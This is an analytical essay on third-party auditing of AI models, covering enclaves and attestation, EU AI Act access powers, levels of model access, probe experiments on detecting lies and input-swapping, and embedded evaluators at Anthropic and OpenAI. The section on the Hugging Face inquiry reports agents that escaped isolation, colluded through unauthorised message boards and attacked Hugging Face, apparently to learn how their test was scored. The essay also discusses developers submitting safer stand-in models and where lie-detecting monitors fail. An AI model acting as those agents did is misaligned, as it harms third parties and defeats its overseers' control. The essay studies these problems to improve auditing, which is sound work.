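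This is a big exception because the two-sided guarantee depends on that check. Attestation can prove that Google's unread code stayed the same throughout, but not that it didn't leak the prompts. However, Google's model server exchanged data through a local channel inside the machine, which leaves fewer ways for data to leak than a network connection would. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, although its source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process.

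The other worry is that whoever runs the machine could break into the enclave. The partners don't claim that an enclave is unbreakable, but they argue that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break it, so an auditor who finds such collusion unlikely can rely on the enclave. They add that the manufacturer's closed firmware is identical for every customer, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* similarly presents its enclave service, Confidential Space, as protected even from the cloud provider.

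The answer is reasonable when the cloud company has no stake in the test. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, so one of the two possible conspirators was the company under examination. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues propose a design in which each participant verifies the report itself, without a central service, but they concede that the pilot required more trust in Google.

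Stolen chip secrets are another danger besides collusion. In *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post on confidential computing, deeglaze argues that one machine with stolen chip secrets is enough, because the cloud company decides which machine runs each job and can send its target there. deeglaze accepts that enclaves make an attack more expensive, but says they won't stop a skilled and well-funded attacker.

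A neutral host would solve part of this problem. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the machine. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone can run the verification service, so a regulator could. Moving Gemini to a competitor's cloud would be awkward for Google, but a separate verifier seems a modest request. Neither a neutral host nor a separate verifier would help with the unread code.

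The pilots look like a better safeguard against accidental contamination than a promise not to keep logs, because the prompts never pass through Google's ordinary systems in readable form. However, AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google not to cheat on purpose. Nothing suggests that Google did cheat, and it would have risked a scandal for a few prompts, but a regulator designing compulsory audits has to plan for a less cooperative company.

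### What attestation leaves open

Even a perfect attestation report covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of an enclave service for AI features in WhatsApp. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking its fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have changed what the software did without changing the fingerprint. The mistake was in how engineers used the enclave, and an auditor who only compared fingerprints would have missed it.

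Weights raise a similar difficulty, because they enter the enclave as data after the software has started. Unless the approved code also computes a hash of the weights, the report does not identify the model. Even then, the hash would help only if the auditor could compare it with a hash of the model that the public uses. The model's name alone doesn't identify the version. Epoch AI has separate entries for two versions, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* and *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)*, and the technical report doesn't specify which one the auditors tested.

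A developer could therefore submit a more cautious model than the one it sells. Beers and Toner leave protection against such a swap to future versions of OpenMined's software. Until then, an auditor could put the same harmless questions to the model in the enclave and to the public service, and compare the answers. This would probably expose a crude substitution, but the answers could also differ without one, because a model's answers vary and a public product may add filters and instructions. The most reliable solution would be for the developer to run its public service in attested enclaves too, with the same published hash.

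An enclave also cannot show that the questions were secret before they arrived. For AVERI's prompts, that assurance comes from MLCommons, which bound its suppliers to non-disclosure and kept the reserve set away from every model. The enclave was supposed to replace promises and records like these, although they now concern the people who wrote the questions and not the developer. Even without a leak, a developer can prepare by training on the 12,000 public practice prompts. That is good if it makes the model safer in general, but if the model only learns to recognise the benchmark's style, the private score will be too high even when the enclave works perfectly.

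The test itself may be poor. MLCommons warns that a good result does not mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark found no critical weakness. Its prompts are artificial, and results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors in automatic grading. AVERI uses human graders, which avoids automatic grading errors but makes the results depend on the graders' judgement. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks avoid the problem of models training on the test but raise problems of trust. Outsiders cannot check the questions for flaws if they cannot read them.

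Double-blind testing adds to this problem because the developer can't read the prompts either. If AVERI had failed Gemini, Google could not have checked whether the grading was fair, or seen which answers to fix, unless AVERI disclosed some of the prompts, which it then could not reuse. An auditor whose findings have legal consequences would need a way to handle such disputes, perhaps by setting aside some prompts to disclose or by letting a third party review the grading confidentially.

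## What AI audit rules demand and how much access an audit needs

Google joined the Gemini pilots voluntarily and agreed on the terms with its auditors. The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the Digital Services Act, lets the European Commission examine general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, even if the developer objects. In the United States, developers have so far mostly made voluntary promises about outside audits.

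### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), each request must specify the components and conditions of access and set a deadline. A request can cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, tools for inspecting and changing the system's state during use, and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

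The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the developer must not let technical or other constraints materially impede it. A veto over each program, like the one Dailymotion had, would probably count as such a constraint. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage.

To protect the developer's secrets, Article 3 of the regulation requires appointed experts to keep sensitive information confidential, maintain security protocols and declare their interests. The Commission assesses experts' security before appointing them and can dismiss any who fail to protect secrets. Articles 2 and 3 do not name any privacy technology or provide an equivalent of the secure processing environments in the Digital Services Act rules. The Commission sets the technical means, so it could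 still require an enclave or compute-to-data. A developer could request either but apparently could not compel the Commission to use it.

### Codes and promises

The rules for testing by private auditors are less strict. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the Code does not explain what this means in practice. It does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week.

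The American commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not by itself settle what they may examine.

### Secrecy for the auditor

Article 2(3) of the Commission's regulation also protects the auditor's secrets. The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. It is difficult to check that the developer has done so. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, similarly say it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify the "zero data retention" options that some developers offer. An enclave with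 attestation could provide some of the evidence needed to verify such claims.

Their paper defines the problem using sets of information. $P_M$ is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and $R_E$ is what the evaluator requires from the owner. Likewise, $P_E$ is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and $R_M$ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty, meaning that each side requires something the other wants to keep private.

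The second overlap exists because the owner wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling material securely. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the test questions even though the owner has no obvious need for them.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that audit methods need protection as well as test questions, and compare AI testing to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emissions controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model during it.

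The paper finds that existing arrangements mostly protect owners. Owners can refuse terms they dislike, so evaluators have little bargaining power. The paper criticises OpenMined's early design because the owner reads and approves all the audit code, and the 2024 enclave trial because it revealed the model's architecture. The Gemini pilots have since addressed part of this criticism. The paper also warns that a badly designed legal duty could reverse the imbalance and put model security at risk.

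One objection is that evaluators benefit from telling the model's owner about their methods. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that owners can give most of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Evaluators might still spend time rediscovering things the owner already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues consider this acceptable for the sake of independence.

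The argument is convincing for secret tests, but "necessary" is too strong for external evaluation as a whole, because an auditor who studies existing logs, as in the platform pilots, needs to keep much less secret.

### Levels of access

Debates about access usually distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only ask a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access gives a full view, including the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) concluded that white-box access, together with "outside-the-box" information such as documentation, allows substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

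Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access with information and time to get three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question it, including versions without safety training; read its written reasoning; turn filters on and off | System prompt, broad topics of the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
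| 2 | Retrain it on the auditor's data, change how it picks words, see word probabilities | Detailed evaluation methods, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | See activations and gradients (the signals that guide training), retrain it towards a custom objective | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They accept that others may read the Code differently. They consider level 2 clearly within reach for frontier companies. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

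### Three audits, measured

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For instance, a backdoor may be very hard to find from outside, even for an auditor who has the full training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested experimentally whether an auditor who sees less of a model can make up for it with more queries or more computing power.

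The researchers simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how far the probe's access extended into the model, from the final answer back through the hidden layers towards the input. They also varied the number of queries and the probe's computing power, which they measured by its number of adjustable parameters. They ran every combination 64 times.

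The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with features x, and a is the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and gave the probes 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Exposing more of the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

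The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by returning the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries for each. They chose false inputs that were close to the real ones but got the opposite answer from the model, with similar confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

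With only the yes-or-no answer, the probes stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they had. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. Together, these gains brought the probes to roughly 0.69, which is still poor detection, although the average includes very small query budgets. More queries helped up to about 100, but a bigger probe rarely did.

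The third task was to detect lies by four real language models with downloadable weights: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The lies came from transcripts in which the models were told to deceive and wrongly answered a question they otherwise got right. The probes were trained on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts per model.

The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 for a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

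Probes using only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. For Mistral, extra transcripts could also make up for missing hidden layers. A law that fixed the depth of access based on a study of one model could therefore be unsuitable for another.

The high scores also depended on testing the probes on the kind of lie they had been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds. When models changed their answers because a request seemed harmful, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47. Using hidden layers slightly lowered scores for this kind of lie, and adding training transcripts often lowered scores on new kinds too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had fit too closely to the features of one kind of lie.

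The experiments support the idea that the access an audit needs depends on the question it is meant to answer, but their exact figures shouldn't be written into law. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features, the lies came from a benchmark, and a better audit method might get better results with the same resources. The result for lies is still a problem for level 2 of Charnock and colleagues' scheme, which, as they list it, includes word probabilities but not the hidden layers.

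### Which audits could run remotely

Compute-to-data suits fairness audits well because they need many outputs and little knowledge of the model's interior, and the auditor's code can run where real users' records are stored. However, if the owner protects those records with a privacy budget, the budget limits the auditor's queries, which are one of the two resources that matter most for a fairness audit. The LinkedIn pilot, which compared industries and ranking algorithms, is the closest trial to such an audit so far.

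An enclave may remove much of the need to look inside the model to guard against manipulation. The cheating that Goyal and colleagues simulated works because the auditor can't tell which input the model processed. If attested software takes the auditor's input and returns the output, a developer would find it much harder to switch inputs unnoticed. However, the auditor would have to be able to inspect that software, which AVERI could not fully do with Gemini.

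In principle, lie detection could also work in an enclave. The auditor's probe would read a hidden layer inside the enclave, and only a score would come out. The developer would not learn how the probe works, and the auditor would not receive the activations. The Gemini pilots did not try this, as they tested only the model's answers. A score alone would do little to help the auditor work out why a probe had failed on a new kind of lie.

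Training data is another candidate for this kind of access, and OpenMined has tried it with the research group EleutherAI. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration in which outside evaluators queried a non-public training dataset without access to the model or the sensitive data. Such queries are good for checking whether a dataset contains a particular text, which Bucknall and colleagues say may help to identify copyright violations but is probably insufficient for a broad search for harmful content.

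### Auditors inside the company

The alternative is to trust a few people with confidential information. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

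Even without a veto, a company can redact much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must still trust METR's judgement of it.

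OpenAI followed in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

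NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but also concludes that the pilot offers less access than Altman promised.

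### What the Hugging Face inquiry left out

An earlier inquiry at OpenAI shows how much the terms matter. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test scored their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account of the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and answered seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had added.

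The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies worked.

OpenAI also limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material that the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope. The researchers couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers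 couldn't use it either.

Within those limits, being on site helped a lot. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the visiting researchers questioned how it had chosen the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually added 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The visitors also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first, the visitors thought the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a leading organiser. A remote program that counted messages by project phase would have run without errors and produced counts based on the same misreading.

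OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR says that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR also says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It relied on one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

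No law required this inquiry. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly.

### Programs or people

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An enclave can run a test on an unfinished model if the developer supplies one, but it takes a person to interview staff or notice that a dataset looks oddly selective. Evaluators working inside the company are clearly better for open-ended investigations.

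Privacy technology works better than employee-like access for questions that an auditor can write down in advance and wants to ask repeatedly. A company can host only so many outsiders with employee-like access, and it will prefer people it already trusts. With privacy technology, hundreds of auditors could submit programs, and one auditor could repeat the same test on every new version of a model. The company and the auditor can also agree before a test which results to release, and software can then release them automatically. With embedded staff, the company decides on redactions after it has seen the findings.

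Article 92 would let the Commission both place experts inside the company and run secret tests in an enclave. The Commission may struggle to find suitable experts, because when it judges a candidate's independence it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations that now know these companies best, such as METR and Apollo Research, would have to explain the agreements that gave them access.
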